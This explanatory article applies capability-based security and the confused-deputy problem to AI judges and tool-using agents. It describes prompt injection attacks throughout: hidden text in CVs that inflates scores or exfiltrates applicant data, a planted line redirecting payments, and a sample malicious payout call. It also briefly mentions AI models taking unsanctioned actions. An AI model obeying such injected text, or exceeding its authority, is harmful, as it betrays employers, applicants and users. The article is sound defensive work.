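# Capability-based security for AI judges: preventing confused deputies

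## How a model judge becomes a confused deputy

In capability-based security, a program can act on a resource, such as a file or a mailbox, only through a capability, which is an unforgeable reference that both identifies the resource and carries permission to use it. Operating-system designers were building on the idea by the 1970s, and security researchers now apply it to software agents that run on language models.

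A model judge is a language model whose output decides something about a text or an action, such as a score, ranking, approval or triage label. Employers use model judges to screen job applications, and AI developers use them to compare models, filter training data and supply the reward signals that train other models. The people who write the text being judged often want a particular verdict, and the judge may also have tools, passwords or access to private records. If the text can steer the verdict or the judge's use of that access, the judge is a confused deputy, which is a program that uses its own authority for someone who lacks it. The term predates language models and comes from an accident with a compiler.

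### The compiler and the billing file

*The Confused Deputy* (Norm Hardy, 1988) describes the accident, which happened about eleven years earlier at Tymshare, a company that sold time on shared computers. Tymshare kept a compiler (a program that translates source code into a form the machine can run) in the system directory SYSX. Customers ran the compiler by name and could name a file to receive optional debugging output. The compiler also collected statistics on which language features people used and wrote them to the file STAT in SYSX. To allow this, Tymshare's staff gave the compiler a "home files license", a marking that let it write to files in its own directory.

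SYSX also held BILL, the file with the company's billing information. A customer learned the file's name and gave it to the compiler as the place to write debugging output. The compiler passed the name to the operating system with a request to open the file for writing. The operating system found the licence and opened the file. The compiler then wrote the debugging output over the billing records, and Tymshare lost them.

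The customer supplied the name of the file, but the permission to write to it came from Tymshare. The request to the operating system did not record that the compiler was then working for the customer and not for the company. Hardy traced the fault to the compiler running "with authority stemming from two sources" and having no way to keep them apart.

Hardy considered the obvious patches. The compiler could refuse any output file outside the customer's own directory, but customers had good reasons to send output elsewhere. It could refuse files in SYSX, but that name did not exist when the programmers wrote that part of the code, and some people had legitimate access to the directory. It could refuse BILL in particular, but then someone would have to edit the compiler whenever a new sensitive file appeared. The code had been correct until somebody granted the licence. Tymshare later added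 a system call that let a program choose which of its two authorities to use, but some programs soon needed more than two. Hardy proposed that the customer hand over a capability for the output file instead of its name.

*Capability Myths Demolished* (Miller, Yee and Shapiro, 2003) breaks the accident down into concepts that apply well beyond compilers. Designation is naming the thing to act on, such as a file, an account or a job candidate. Authority is the power to cause an effect on that thing. Ambient authority is authority that a program exercises without selecting it, so it applies to whatever the program names. The paper compares it to doors that have no keys and open for anyone who qualifies. Unix file permissions work this way. A program that asks to open a file presents no credential, and the request either succeeds or fails. Tymshare's licence was also ambient.

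Their retelling differs from Hardy's account in one detail. In their version, the compiler has permission to write to BILL because it records billing information there itself. They treat the change as a simplification, but it also rules out one explanation of the accident. A reader of Hardy's account can blame a licence that was too broad, since the compiler needed only STAT. In the retelling, the compiler needs its permission, and the accident still happens because one party granted the permission and another chose the file.

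*A Framework for Formalizing LLM Agent Security* (2026) uses the term more narrowly, for cases in which a properly identified user asks an agent for something that the agent may access but the user may not. If $\mathbf{R}$ is the set of permitted pairs of subject and resource, then (user, target) lies outside $\mathbf{R}$ and (agent, target) lies inside it. This definition covers an employee who gets everyone's salary by asking the office assistant. It excludes a stranger whose text reaches the assistant through a document, because the stranger never logged in. The wider sense, which includes the stranger, is the one that matters for judges, because the people with the most to gain from a verdict are usually not users of the system.

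### Instructions and data in one stream

Al Masoud, Anju and colleagues (2026), in *Security in LLM-as-a-Judge*, define a model judge as a function:

$$R = P_\theta(X_n, C)$$

Here $X_n$ is the set of $n$ items under evaluation, $C$ is the context (the task instructions, the scoring criteria and perhaps some worked examples), $\theta$ is the model's parameters and $R$ is the result. With one item, the judging is point-wise, and the judge gives an absolute score or label. With two, it is pair-wise, and the judge picks the better one. With more than two, it is list-wise, and the judge produces a ranking. A judge of CVs could grade each applicant alone, compare applicants two at a time, or rank all of them together.

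The notation keeps $X_n$ and $C$ apart as two arguments of a function, but in a working system the developer's software usually joins the instructions, the criteria and the CV into one text. It splits that text into tokens (words or fragments of words) and gives the model the whole sequence. The model repeatedly computes a likely next token from all the tokens before it. This procedure makes no distinction in kind between tokens from the employer and tokens from the applicant.

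Prompt injection exploits this. It is untrusted text, meaning any text an attacker could have written or changed, that makes a model depart from what its operator or user asked. In *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, a December 2025 article for the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, David C gives the example of recruitment software that asks a model to score a CV against some requirements, when the CV contains hidden text telling the model to approve the candidate. He contrasts this with SQL injection, an older attack in which someone types database commands into a web form. Programmers can prevent that attack with parameterised queries, which guarantee that the database never interprets the form's contents as a command. Language models have no such mechanism, so David C calls a language model an "inherently confusable deputy". He has no proof, but based on how current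 models work, he thinks there is a good chance that nobody will ever fix prompt injection the way programmers fixed SQL injection.

Developers put tags around each stretch of text to mark it as system instructions, a user's message or the output of a tool. Training is then supposed to teach the model to use tool output as information without following instructions in it. But the tags are part of the same stream of text, and Ye, Cui and Hadfield-Menell (2026), in *Prompt Injection as Role Confusion*, found that models give them less weight than their designers intended. They trained probes, simple classifiers that read a model's internal activations, on identical passages wrapped in different tags, so that the probes could learn only the effect of the tags. In ordinary conversation, the probes identified a passage as the role it sounded like, about as strongly under the wrong tag as under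 the right one. The amount of confusion they measured also predicted whether attacks would work. Across 1,000 attempts to make an agent leak private data, the success rate was 2% where the probes found the least confusion and 70% where they found the most. These measurements are limited to models whose internals researchers can access, and a later model might track its tags better.

A model that works this way is a worse deputy than Tymshare's compiler. The compiler's customer could supply only a file name, and fixed code determined everything else. The author of a CV can propose an operation, its target and its content, in a form the programmer never anticipated. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (Surapani, Kakitapelli and colleagues, 2026), a review of 89 primary sources, describes prompt injection as a variant of the confused deputy in which an agent acts on outside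 content with the authority of the human at the top of the chain. It adds that the component that picks an action, the person who asked for the task, the software that holds the credentials and the service that receives the request may all be separate, whereas Tymshare's compiler both picked the action and held the credentials.

### The two powers of a judge

An employer uses a model judge to screen applicants. The judge receives a job description, a scoring guide, and one CV at a time, and returns a score out of 100. It can also read the applicant database, send email from the recruiting team's address, and advance a candidate to the interview stage.

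Some commercial products combine these functions. A datasheet from Workday, which makes personnel software, advertises one agent that engages, screens and schedules candidates automatically, and others that decide which candidates deserve priority. Business Today (2026) reported in September that LinkedIn was connecting its Hiring Assistant to hundreds of applicant-tracking systems to give it access to applicants' data and CVs. These sources show that such tools exist, but not how much authority a typical employer gives them.

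The judge in the example has two kinds of power. The first comes from the tools and credentials it holds: the database connection, the mail account and the button that advances a candidate. The second comes from what other systems do with its verdict. A score of 85 has no effect until the recruiting software sorts by it, rejects everyone below 60 or books interviews for everyone above 80.

A formal description by You, Cai and colleagues (2026), in *A Survey on Agent-as-a-Judge*, makes the division visible. At each step $t$ the judge chooses an action $a_t$ on the basis of its current state $s_t$, receives an observation, and updates the state. After the last step $T$ it issues a verdict:

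$$a_t \sim \pi(\cdot \mid s_t), \qquad \hat{y} = g(s_T)$$

The judge uses its tools through the actions $a_t$ and returns the verdict $\hat{y}$. Because the CV is part of the initial state $s_0$, the CV can influence both. A judge without tools takes no outside actions but still returns $\hat{y}$. Outside hiring, You et al. list comparing models, filtering synthetic training data and providing reward signals for reinforcement learning among the uses of such verdicts. They warn that when verdicts serve as rewards, later training may reinforce the judge's systematic errors.

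The same effect can fall under either power, depending on how an engineer designs the system. If the judge advances candidates by calling a function, the engineer can delete the function or put a check in front of it. If the recruiting software automatically advances everyone the judge scores above 80, the judge still decides who advances, but the engineer has no function to delete.

*Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections* (Beurer-Kellner, Buesser and colleagues, 2025) lists attackers' aims, including unauthorised tool use, theft of protected data and manipulation of the agent's reasoning or output. For a CV-screening judge, these aims divide between the two powers.

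An applicant could submit a CV containing white text on a white background, which a recruiter cannot see but the software extracts with the rest. If the judge treats that text as an instruction, it could use its tools to look up other applicants' records and email them to an outside address. This would repeat Tymshare's accident. The applicant designates the records and the address, while the employer supplies the authority to read the database and send mail. That authority is ambient because the mail account works for any recipient, no matter who proposed it.

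An attacker can manipulate the verdict without triggering a tool call, by including text in a CV that raises its score or, where the judge sees several CVs together, lowers other candidates' scores. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues include both attacks in their threat model for a screening assistant. The judge was supposed to read this CV and score this candidate, so the employer authorised every operation it performs. Like the deputy in the retelling by Miller and colleagues, the judge needs every permission it holds.

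Applicants do try this. Zhang, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Real-World Prompt Injection Attacks in LLM-based Resume Screening*, examined 196,682 real CVs from the recruiting-software company hireEZ. Their detector searched each PDF for text that a human reader would not see because it was tiny or matched the background, then used a language model to separate deliberate manipulation from formatting accidents. It flagged 2,030 CVs, about 1%. Manual checks suggested that about one in seven flags was false, but the researchers still regard 1% as a lower bound because the detector can also miss cases.

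More than 90% of the flagged CVs contained no instruction, only hidden lists of skills or invented experience. Such lists appeared in CVs from 2019, when applicants were presumably targeting keyword-matching software. The share of flagged CVs rose from between 0.6% and 0.8% before 2024 to about 1.2% in 2024. Whether a hidden list is prompt injection depends on what the employer asked for. The list defeats a request to assess the document that a recruiter would see, but if the employer wanted a score for whatever text the file contains, the judge has followed the request, but with false data. The figures count attempts, which may not change a score. *ResumeShield* (2026), a benchmark for attacks on CV screening, counts an attack as a success only when the screening outcome changes.

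People disagree about whether limiting what a fooled judge can do gives stronger guarantees than trying to keep it from being fooled. David C favours limiting the judge's authority. This approach assumes that some attacks will succeed and uses capabilities, or ordinary code outside the model, to limit the damage. Detection, defined broadly to include filters, classifiers, training and the marking of data, aims to make hostile text less likely to fool the judge. A third approach builds on Surapani and colleagues' distinction between who granted an authority and where the content behind a request came from. The system would track that origin and block untrusted text from influencing a protected action or result without explicit approval.

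## The case for limiting authority: capabilities and checks outside the model

People who favour limiting authority assume that an attacker will eventually fool the judge, so they design the system so that a fooled judge can do little harm. David C argues that programmers can fix an ordinary confused deputy, such as Tymshare's compiler, but not an "inherently confusable" language model, and that the system's owner can therefore only make attacks rarer and less harmful. He writes that if the owner cannot accept the remaining risk, the task may be a poor use for a language model.

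David C assumes that the possible harm is whatever an attacker could do with direct access to the model's tools. For a judge that screens CVs, this would be the harm an applicant could do with access to the applicant database and the recruiting team's mailbox. He wants designers to concentrate on safeguards in ordinary code, which constrain the system's actions no matter what the model has read. One such safeguard is a deterministic gate, code outside the model that allows or refuses each proposed action under a fixed policy. He still recommends marking untrusted data and logging failed tool calls, since an attacker will probably need several tries. But he warns against filters that search for known phrases, because attackers can endlessly reword their instructions, and against any product whose seller promises to stop prompt injection.

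He also endorses a rule from an online exchange between Simon Willison, a software developer who writes about prompt injection, and Baibhav Bista. When a model processes text from someone, its privileges should drop to that person's. An applicant cannot read other applicants' records or send email as the recruiting team, so a judge that has opened the applicant's CV should not be able to either. The rule works well for tools but less well for the verdict, because an applicant has no right to score their own CV, and a judge that cannot score has no purpose.

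Government guidance has moved in the same direction. The Australian Signals Directorate's *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026), written with five agencies from the United States, Canada, New Zealand and the United Kingdom, describes a company whose software agent approves purchases. The company gives the agent broad access to its financial systems, email and contracts, and reviews those permissions only when it installs the agent. An attacker who compromises a minor tool in the agent's workflow can then change contracts and approve payments. The logs look normal because every action carries the agent's own identity. The agencies recommend checking permission at each request, granting the least access the task needs, and using such agents only for low-risk work. They also recommend filters for prompt injection, so limiting authority is one of several layers of protection they advise.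 In August 2026, after several incidents in which AI models took unsanctioned actions, the UK's National Cyber Security Centre published interim advice that again stressed sandboxing, human oversight and tightly controlled access, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *NCSC Urges Stronger Controls for Agentic AI Systems*.

OpenAI applied the idea to a consumer product with ChatGPT's Lockdown Mode, which Willison (2026) welcomed. The mode limits outbound network requests, so a successful injection has fewer ways to send private data to an attacker. OpenAI acknowledges on its help page that an injection could still affect the accuracy of a response, which in a judge's case is the verdict.

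### What a capability adds

Mainstream operating systems control access with lists that record who may do what with each file. A program requests a file by name, but the permission is stored separately, and anyone can type the name, as the customer did with Tymshare's billing file. As Miller and colleagues put it, confused deputies are likely when names and permissions are passed through a system separately and combined only at the end.

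A capability system combines designation (identifying a resource) and authority (permission to use it) in a single reference. Miller and colleagues call this property "no designation without authority". They call a related property "no ambient authority", meaning that a program must select the permission it uses each time it acts. The first property implies the second, because a program cannot identify a file without presenting the capability for it.

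Limiting a program's authority need not make more work for users. Habitat Chronicles' *What Are Capabilities?* (2017), an introductory essay, uses the example of opening a document in Microsoft Word. At present, the user picks a file from a dialog box, the operating system gives Word the file's name, and Word uses that name to open the file. Word could open any other file that the user may open in the same way. In a capability system, the operating system would open the chosen file and give Word a reference to that file alone. The user would click the same buttons, but Word could not access anything else.

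The same change repairs the compiler. Tymshare gives the compiler a capability for writing to the statistics file. A customer who wants debugging output gives it a second capability, for a file that the customer can already write to. The compiler uses the first for statistics and the second for debugging output. The customer has no capability for the billing file to give the compiler, and typing the file's name does not supply one. The repair also works in the retelling by Miller and colleagues, where the compiler legitimately needs to write to the billing file, because the compiler uses that capability only for billing, never on a customer's behalf.

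That last step depends on the compiler's programmer. Miller and colleagues compare a careless program to someone who tries every key on the ring until a door opens, and they say that a deputy must keep track of what each permission is for. A compiler can do this because its code fixes which capability goes with which task. Nothing guarantees that a language model will keep to such a pairing. If a CV-screening judge holds a capability for the recruiting team's mailbox, hostile text in a CV could lead the judge to use it. When the deputy is a model, protection therefore comes mainly from withholding capabilities from it.

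Engineers can limit a judge's permissions through attenuation, which means passing on a permission in a narrower form. Someone with full access to a file system can create an intermediary program that answers requests to read one file and ignores all others, then hand over a reference to that program. *A Five-Plane Reference Architecture for Runtime Governance of Production AI Agents* (2026) states the rule that a holder can derive a weaker capability but never a stronger one. In the hiring example, the recruiting software would keep its access to the whole applicant database and give the judge a capability for reading a single CV. Hidden text could still contain a request for other applicants' records, but the judge would have no way to reach them.

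Critics have long claimed that capabilities cannot be confined, meaning that nobody can stop a program from passing them on. Miller and colleagues trace much of this belief to an argument that W. E. Boebert published in 1984. In Boebert's example, Bob is cleared to read secret files. He may also read a non-secret file but may not write to it, because he could leak secrets that way. Alice has no clearance but may write to the non-secret file. She stores her write capability in it as data. Bob reads the file, extracts the capability and uses it to copy secrets into the file.

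Miller and colleagues agree that this attack works on the system Boebert described. But it requires a system that lets capabilities travel wherever data can, and nearly all capability systems handle the two separately. When they are separate, Bob can read the file's data without obtaining any capability stored there. A program also needs a capability to reach a recipient before it can pass anything on, so an engineer can confine the program by giving it no capability to reach anyone outside. Applying this reply to language models takes some care, because a model reads and writes text. If a secret access token appears in its context, the token is data, and the model could copy it into an email.

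Access given through a capability can be revoked, using a simple method David Redell described in 1974. This addresses another common objection, that nobody can take back the capability itself. Suppose Alice wants to give Bob access to a resource and be able to end it later. She creates a forwarder that passes Bob's messages to the resource, gives Bob a capability for the forwarder, and keeps the ability to turn it off. When she does, Bob still has his capability, but it no longer gives him access to the resource. Anyone he passed it to loses access at the same moment.

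Capabilities join designation to authority, and the confused deputy attack arises where the two are separated. A short entry by GNU, the free-software project, describes this correctly, as does the motto that Habitat Chronicles credits to Hardy: "don't separate designation from authority". Recent writing about AI agents often states the reverse. *A Five-Plane Reference Architecture* attributes the compiler's accident to a program that conflates the authority to act with the designation of its target, and Mellafe Zuvic (2026), in *Capability Gates Are Not Authorization*, writes that confused deputies arise "when authority and designation are conflated". This wording is defensible if it means that the deputy wrongly treats a name as if it came with permission. As design advice, though, it would lead an engineer to keep names and permissions further apart, the arrangement under which Tymshare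 lost its billing records.

### One payment through AGENTCAP

*AGENTCAP* (Kabbinamakki Suresh and Gao, 2026) applies these ideas to agents that use tools. Suppose a user asks an assistant to pay an electricity bill. The assistant reads the bill and proposes a call to the send_money tool with a recipient and an amount. A software wrapper intercepts the proposed call and submits it to a policy engine, along with the model's declared intent. The engine either refuses the call or issues a signed token. A separate gateway verifies the token and forwards the call to the bank's tool. Everything except the model is ordinary code, and the developer supplies the policy.

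The engine issues the token only if seven conditions hold:

1. The agent is not in a sandbox because of earlier suspicious behaviour.
2. The tool appears in the policy's catalogue.
3. Protected parameters, which for send_money means the recipient, come from an acceptable source.
4. The policy permits the declared intent. For send_money, the choices are paying a bill and sending a payment.
5. The agent's trust score is high enough, in this case at least 0.8.
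6. The agent already holds a valid token for each prerequisite, in this case checking the balance.
7. The new token would not complete a forbidden combination with others that the agent holds in the same session.

The token holds thirteen items. Seven set its limits: the agent and session it belongs to, the action $a$ and resource $r$ it covers, the declared intent, the number of calls allowed $b$ and the expiry time $e$. The other six are an identifier, the time of issue, the agent's trust score at that time, the prerequisites, the groups used to detect forbidden combinations, and a pointer to an entry in the audit log. For send_money, the action is "write", the resource is the account's transfers, and the token covers one call within 30 seconds. The engine signs the token so that the gateway can detect any alteration. The gateway also checks that the token has not expired or been revoked,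 that it has calls left, and that its agent, action and resource match the request.

Now suppose the bill contains a hidden line telling the assistant to pay a stranger. The model can follow the attacker's instruction and still meet most of the conditions, because the tool is in the catalogue, "pay a bill" is a permitted intent, and the model can check the balance first. The source check on the recipient stops the payment. The policy's author marks some sources as trusted, such as the user's instruction and selected fields in the application, and others as untrusted, such as the free text of retrieved documents. During the task, the system records the values that each source supplied and rejects a recipient that came only from untrusted text. If the user had also named that recipient, the payment would go through.

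This supplies the information the operating system at Tymshare lacked about who had chosen the file. However, the check can also block legitimate requests. If a user says only "pay this bill", the recipient comes from the document, so the engine would block the payment unless the policy's author had decided to trust the field that names the recipient.

The trust score can also interfere with legitimate work. Under the default settings, each refusal or suspicious outcome multiplies the score by 0.7, while a normal outcome closes only 1% of the gap between the score and 1. An agent starts at 0.8, the minimum for sending money. One refusal lowers the score to 0.56, and by these rules the agent then needs 79 normal outcomes in a row before it can make payments again. An attacker who cannot redirect a payment may therefore still be able to prevent one. Kabbinamakki Suresh and Gao tested 23 settings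 and found that the system never blocked a legitimate request, but each trial included only one.

An agent that holds a token can delegate it to another agent in the same session, for example from a supervisor to a worker, if the policy permits delegation between those types. For a parent token $\tau$ and a child token $\tau'$, the rules are:

$$a' = a, \quad r' = r, \quad b' \le b, \quad e' \le e, \quad d' < d$$

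When a supervisor delegates a token in AGENTCAP, the action and resource stay the same. The number of calls cannot grow, the expiry cannot move later, and $d$, the number of further delegations allowed, must fall at each step. The gateway checks every link back to the token that the policy engine issued. *DelegateGuard* (2026), another system for delegated work, explains that such rules are useful even where software already labels data by origin, because they catch a worker that creates broader permissions for its own helpers or reuses expired ones. AGENTCAP's supervisor can give a worker fewer calls or less time, but it cannot reduce permission to write to permission to read, or access to all transfers to access to one.

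Kabbinamakki Suresh and Gao tested the system on two benchmarks that plant hostile instructions in the material an agent reads. AgentDojo has 97 ordinary tasks and 949 attacked ones, covering banking, travel, Slack and office work. InjecAgent has 1,054 attacked tasks. The attack success rate is the share of attacked tasks in which the agent carried out the attacker's action, and utility is the share of tasks in which it did what the user asked.

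| Benchmark and model | Attack success, without → with AGENTCAP | Utility under attack, without → with | Loss of utility with no attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| AgentDojo, GPT-4o | 45.63% → 5.09% | 73.61% → 74.88% | 3.1 points |
| AgentDojo, GPT-5.4 | 33.23% → 0% | 75.68% → 75.04% | 7.2 points |
| InjecAgent, GPT-4o | 23.24% → 8.63% | 74.10% → 69.92% | 3.9 points |
| InjecAgent, GPT-5.4 | 11.95% → 0% | 72.96% → 69.92% | 2.0 points |

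Each figure comes from a single run, so small differences in utility may be noise, although the fall in attack success is too large to be. But the attacks were fixed in advance, and Kabbinamakki Suresh and Gao leave attackers who adapt to the defence for future work. They also wrote each AgentDojo policy after reading the users' task descriptions, though they froze it before the test and included no rules about particular attacks. A developer who cannot foresee users' requests would probably lose more utility.

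The attacks that still succeeded against GPT-4o fell into three groups. In the first, the policy did not protect the parameter that the attacker changed. In the second, the policy protected the parameter, but the hostile value came through an unlabelled field. In the third, the attacker aimed only to change the agent's written answer, which a check on tool calls cannot prevent. Text in a CV that manipulates an AI judge into raising the candidate's score is an attack of this third kind.

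### A capability or an access check

AGENTCAP's tokens resemble what Miller and colleagues call "capabilities as keys". Their example is SPKI, in which a program presents a signed certificate that states a resource and a kind of access. They don't think a key is a good analogy for a capability, because someone can name a door without holding its key. The table gives part of their comparison.

| | Access lists | Capabilities as keys | Object capabilities |
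|---|---|---|---|
| Does naming a resource always convey permission to use it? | No | No | Yes |
| Must a program select the permission it uses? | No | Yes | Yes |
| Must a program already have access to a recipient in order to pass it a permission? | Unspecified | No | Yes |

In AGENTCAP, the model can name any tool and any recipient. The policy engine decides whether an agent of this kind may do what the model has named, and if so, the wrapper collects a token. The model selects a declared intent but does not present any permission from the user. So far, this is an access check with a signed record of the result. It becomes more like a capability system when a supervisor agent delegates to a worker agent, because the worker can use only what the supervisor passed on.

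The token's thirteen items also leave out the recipient and amount of a payment. The engine examines the recipient before it issues the token, but the gateway's listed checks compare only the action and the resource. Paying the approved recipient therefore depends on the wrapper forwarding the same call that it submitted to the engine. Kabbinamakki Suresh and Gao treat the wrapper as trusted, so this is not a hole in the system as they define it. Still, the token alone does not identify the recipient, whereas a classical capability for paying the electricity company could not be used to pay anyone else.

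Kabbinamakki Suresh and Gao's own analysis supports crediting the source check with most of the protection in the payment case. They write that limiting a token's scope is insufficient when an attacker changes the arguments of a legitimate operation. In a small controlled scenario, AGENTCAP blocked all three malicious calls, while a simpler version that limited only lifetime and number of calls let eight calls through before its allowance ran out. It is less clear which checks stopped other kinds of attack, because they did not rerun the benchmarks with one check removed at a time. The list of permitted intents or the ban on certain combinations may have stopped some of those attacks.

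*Tracking Capabilities for Safer Agents* (Odersky, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) presents TACIT, a system that follows the classical model more closely. The agent writes short programs in Scala, a programming language, instead of calling tools directly, and a compiler checks each program before it runs. Capabilities are ordinary objects within the program. In one example, an agent that compares contracts receives a reference to a document database and another to the file where it should write its summary. The compiler rejects the agent's program if it tries to use anything for which it has no reference. The compiler also tracks which capabilities each piece of code could use, so a program cannot save a temporary permission and use it later.

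Odersky and colleagues tested whether an agent would reveal secrets, such as passwords, stored in a software project. They ran 131 trials with each of two models: 120 with planted instructions and 11 in which the user asked for the secrets directly or by impersonating someone with authority. Without protection, Claude Sonnet 4.6 leaked secrets in two trials and MiniMax M2.5 in eleven. When the secrets were in a protected container that the agent's code could process but not reveal, neither model leaked anything, so the protection did not depend on which model was better at resisting manipulation.

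The models also handled writing Scala well. On simulated customer-service tasks, three models scored 0.8 to 3.7 percentage points higher than with ordinary tool calls, and on a set of programming problems one model's score fell from 43.3% to 41.7%. TACIT stops an influenced agent from exceeding its permissions, but Odersky and colleagues say that it does not stop the influence or guarantee correct results. A program that records "95" as a candidate's score would compile whether or not the candidate deserved it.

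### Permission for a particular call

Mellafe Zuvic, an independent researcher, asks for something simpler than a capability system. The "capability gate" in his title is a control that decides which tools are available to an agent. He argues that making a tool available does not authorize a particular call with particular values. For example, an agent may need a tool that updates the account where a merchant receives its money. The call `update_payout_account(account=acct_ATTACKER_999)` uses that tool correctly and the account number is in the right format, so only a check on the value would reveal that the money would go to the attacker.

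He examined the public code of three toolkits for building agents: LangChain with its companion LangGraph, LlamaIndex, and the Stripe Agent Toolkit, which connects agents to a payments company. He found no code in any of them that runs by default after the model proposes a call, compares the actual values with a policy, and refuses if anything goes wrong. LangChain and LlamaIndex look up the tool by name and run it with the model's arguments, checking at most their format. Developers can add human approval, but it is not the default. Stripe's toolkit restricts the kinds of action available and works within the limits of the developer's access key, but within those limits it forwards the amount, customer and other details the model supplied.

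Mellafe Zuvic does not describe these findings as vulnerabilities. The toolkits leave the check to developers, and a developer who adds one avoids the problem. He read specific versions of the code and did not examine the software on Stripe's servers, which may perform further checks.

The gap matters more if models often propose unauthorised calls. Mellafe Zuvic tested 27 models with attacker's text that presented the forbidden action as a necessary part of the user's task. The twelve cheaper models attempted the action in 60.3% of trials on average, compared with 18.9% for the fifteen flagship models. Two of the cheaper models, GPT-4o mini and GLM-4.5-Air, attempted it every time, while Gemini 3.1 Pro never did. An employer screening thousands of CVs has an obvious reason to choose a cheaper model. These figures are for attempts in a test environment, not successful thefts. Mellafe Zuvic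 sorted the models into the two groups himself by cost, and the comparison has no confidence interval.

Separate tests showed how much the wording of an attack matters. Mistral Large attempted the forbidden action in 2.7% of trials when the request was crude and 45.9% when it seemed to be part of the task, so a developer who tested only crude attacks would have greatly underestimated the risk. For GLM-4.7, the rate rose from 28.3% to 100%. But for Latam-GPT, a Latin American model, the rate with Spanish prompts fell from 24% to 4%.

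His proposed control, ScopeGate, checks each call in ordinary code before the tool runs. It first refuses any tool that the policy does not list. It then compares protected values, such as account numbers, with lists of approved ones. For payments and refunds, the amount must be a real number between zero and a ceiling. Some actions also need a trusted identifier so that the system can recognise repeated requests and stop an agent from making the same payment many times. ScopeGate refuses any call that fails a check or causes an error in its own code. The operator must write the policy without using any model output, because an attacker who could influence the policy could make ScopeGate allow harmful calls.

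Hardy rejected a similar patch for the compiler, because someone would have to update a list of forbidden files whenever a new sensitive file appeared. ScopeGate instead lists what is allowed and refuses a new account until someone approves it, so forgetting to update the policy causes inconvenience rather than theft. But it does not check where a value came from. If the user wants to pay one approved account and hostile text substitutes another, ScopeGate will allow the payment. AGENTCAP's source check could refuse it, unless the second account also appeared in the user's instruction or another trusted source.

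Mellafe Zuvic first confirmed the problem by giving LangChain a fixed malicious call, which changed the payout account in a simulated merchant system. ScopeGate blocked the identical call. He then tried 48 ways to get past ScopeGate, including invisible characters, look-alike letters, misspelled tool names and strange amounts, and the current version blocked them all.

An earlier version of the gate accepted a payment whose amount was NaN, or "not a number", a special value that computers use for undefined results. Any size comparison involving NaN is false, so a rule that refuses amounts above the ceiling lets NaN through. Mellafe Zuvic fixed the bug by requiring the amount to be finite and inside the permitted range, which NaN is not. A programming mistake in a deterministic gate produces the same wrong answer every time.

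He also had a language model attack the gate for 40 rounds, and told the model after each refusal why the call had failed. The model made 29 unauthorised attempts, and ScopeGate blocked them all. Nine of the other rounds produced malformed calls and two produced legitimate ones. In a simulated payment service, two cheaper models each attempted an unauthorised payout in all ten of their trials, and the gate refused every one. In a separate test, the gate allowed all ten legitimate requests.

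These samples are small. If the 29 attempts were a random sample of what an attacker might try, the true success rate could be almost 10% even though none succeeded. By the same calculation, the gate could wrongly refuse about a quarter of legitimate requests even though it refused none of the ten tested. The payments were simulated, and one person designed the gate, the policy and the tests. The most repeated test was also easy for the gate, because the approved list contained only one account, which was not the attacker's. The results show that the code enforces a simple policy fairly well, but they are little help in judging whether a business could write a policy that covers its real payments without refusing many of them.

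A CV-screening judge behind such a gate would be much safer to connect to a mailbox and a database. The gate could limit email to the address on the candidate's application and database queries to the candidate's own record, and hidden text in the CV could not change either limit. The call that advances a candidate to an interview is harder to restrict. Every applicant's identifier has to be on the approved list, because the employer wants the judge to be able to advance any of them. If a hidden instruction gets the judge to advance the applicant who wrote it, the gate allows the call because both the tool and the identifier are approved.

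## The case for separating the reader from the actor

A model behind a deterministic gate still proposes actions after reading a hostile CV. Engineers can instead split the job between a model that reads the CV but has no tools and a component that acts but never reads the CV. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues describe six design patterns for doing this, at least four of which suit judges. Their rule is that once a model has read untrusted text, the text must be unable to trigger a harmful action. The model's output must also be safe for whatever receives it next. They doubt that general-purpose agents built on current language models can offer reliable guarantees, so each pattern gives up some flexibility to limit what an attacker can do.

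### Two models and a controller

The dual-model pattern comes from Willison's *The Dual LLM pattern for building AI assistants* (2023). A privileged model takes the user's requests and can use tools, while a quarantined model reads untrusted text and has no tools. A controller, which is ordinary software, carries messages between them and runs the tools.

Suppose a recruiter asks for a summary of the latest application. The privileged model tells the controller to fetch it. The controller stores the text as `VAR1` and gives the privileged model only that name. When the privileged model requests a summary of `VAR1`, the controller has the quarantined model write one and stores it as `VAR2`. The privileged model then tells the controller to display `VAR2` to the recruiter, without having read any of the applicant's text.

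Willison allows an exception when the quarantined model only has to sort a text into one of several fixed categories. The controller can then check that the answer is one of them and pass it on. For any output that could contain a new injection, the controller passes on only a variable name.

An attacker can still change what the variables contain. Willison (2025), in *CaMeL offers a promising new direction for mitigating prompt injection attacks*, discusses an example from researchers at Google DeepMind. A user asks an assistant to send Bob a document, and Bob's email address is in the meeting notes. The privileged model plans the right steps, but the quarantined model has to extract the address. A hidden line in the notes can make it return the attacker's address, and the controller then sends the document there, which makes the assistant a confused deputy again.

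Kim, Choi and Lee (2025), in *Prompt Flow Integrity to Prevent Privilege Escalation in LLM Agents*, distinguish prompt injection, in which hostile text gives an agent a command, from data injection, in which it supplies information that the agent then uses in a privileged action. Separating the model that reads untrusted text from the privileged model keeps commands from reaching the latter but does not stop false information. Their system therefore adds a check where untrusted data would reach a privileged operation. On AgentDojo, it reduced successful attacks to zero and raised a combined measure of completing tasks and resisting attacks from 27.84% to 55.67%. Some requests are unsafe under any arrangement of the models, such as asking an agent to find an installation guide online and follow it, because the request itself requires the agent to follow untrusted instructions.

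Willison called his own proposal "pretty bad". It makes software more complicated and less pleasant to use, and one mistake that lets untrusted text reach the privileged model removes the protection.

### Other ways to keep text away from actions

In the map-reduce pattern, a separate model without tools reads each document and returns a restricted result, and a further step combines the results. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues give the example of an agent that finds this month's invoices and emails them to the accounts department. A separate, isolated model reads each file and answers only whether it is an invoice. An attacker can write a file that is wrongly marked as an invoice, but could have achieved the same result by sending a real one. The hostile file cannot change how the system treats other files.

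In the plan-then-execute pattern, the model commits to a list of tool calls before it reads any untrusted text. If a user asks an assistant to send today's schedule to a manager, the plan is to read the calendar and then email that manager. A hostile calendar entry can change the body of the email, but it cannot add a step or, in this example, change the recipient. For a judge, the plan might be to read a CV, score it and record the score. The CV could change the score but could not make the judge send email.

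A plan gives less protection when its tools are flexible. If an assistant commits to only finding and moving files, hostile text could still lead it to find sensitive files and move them to a public drive.

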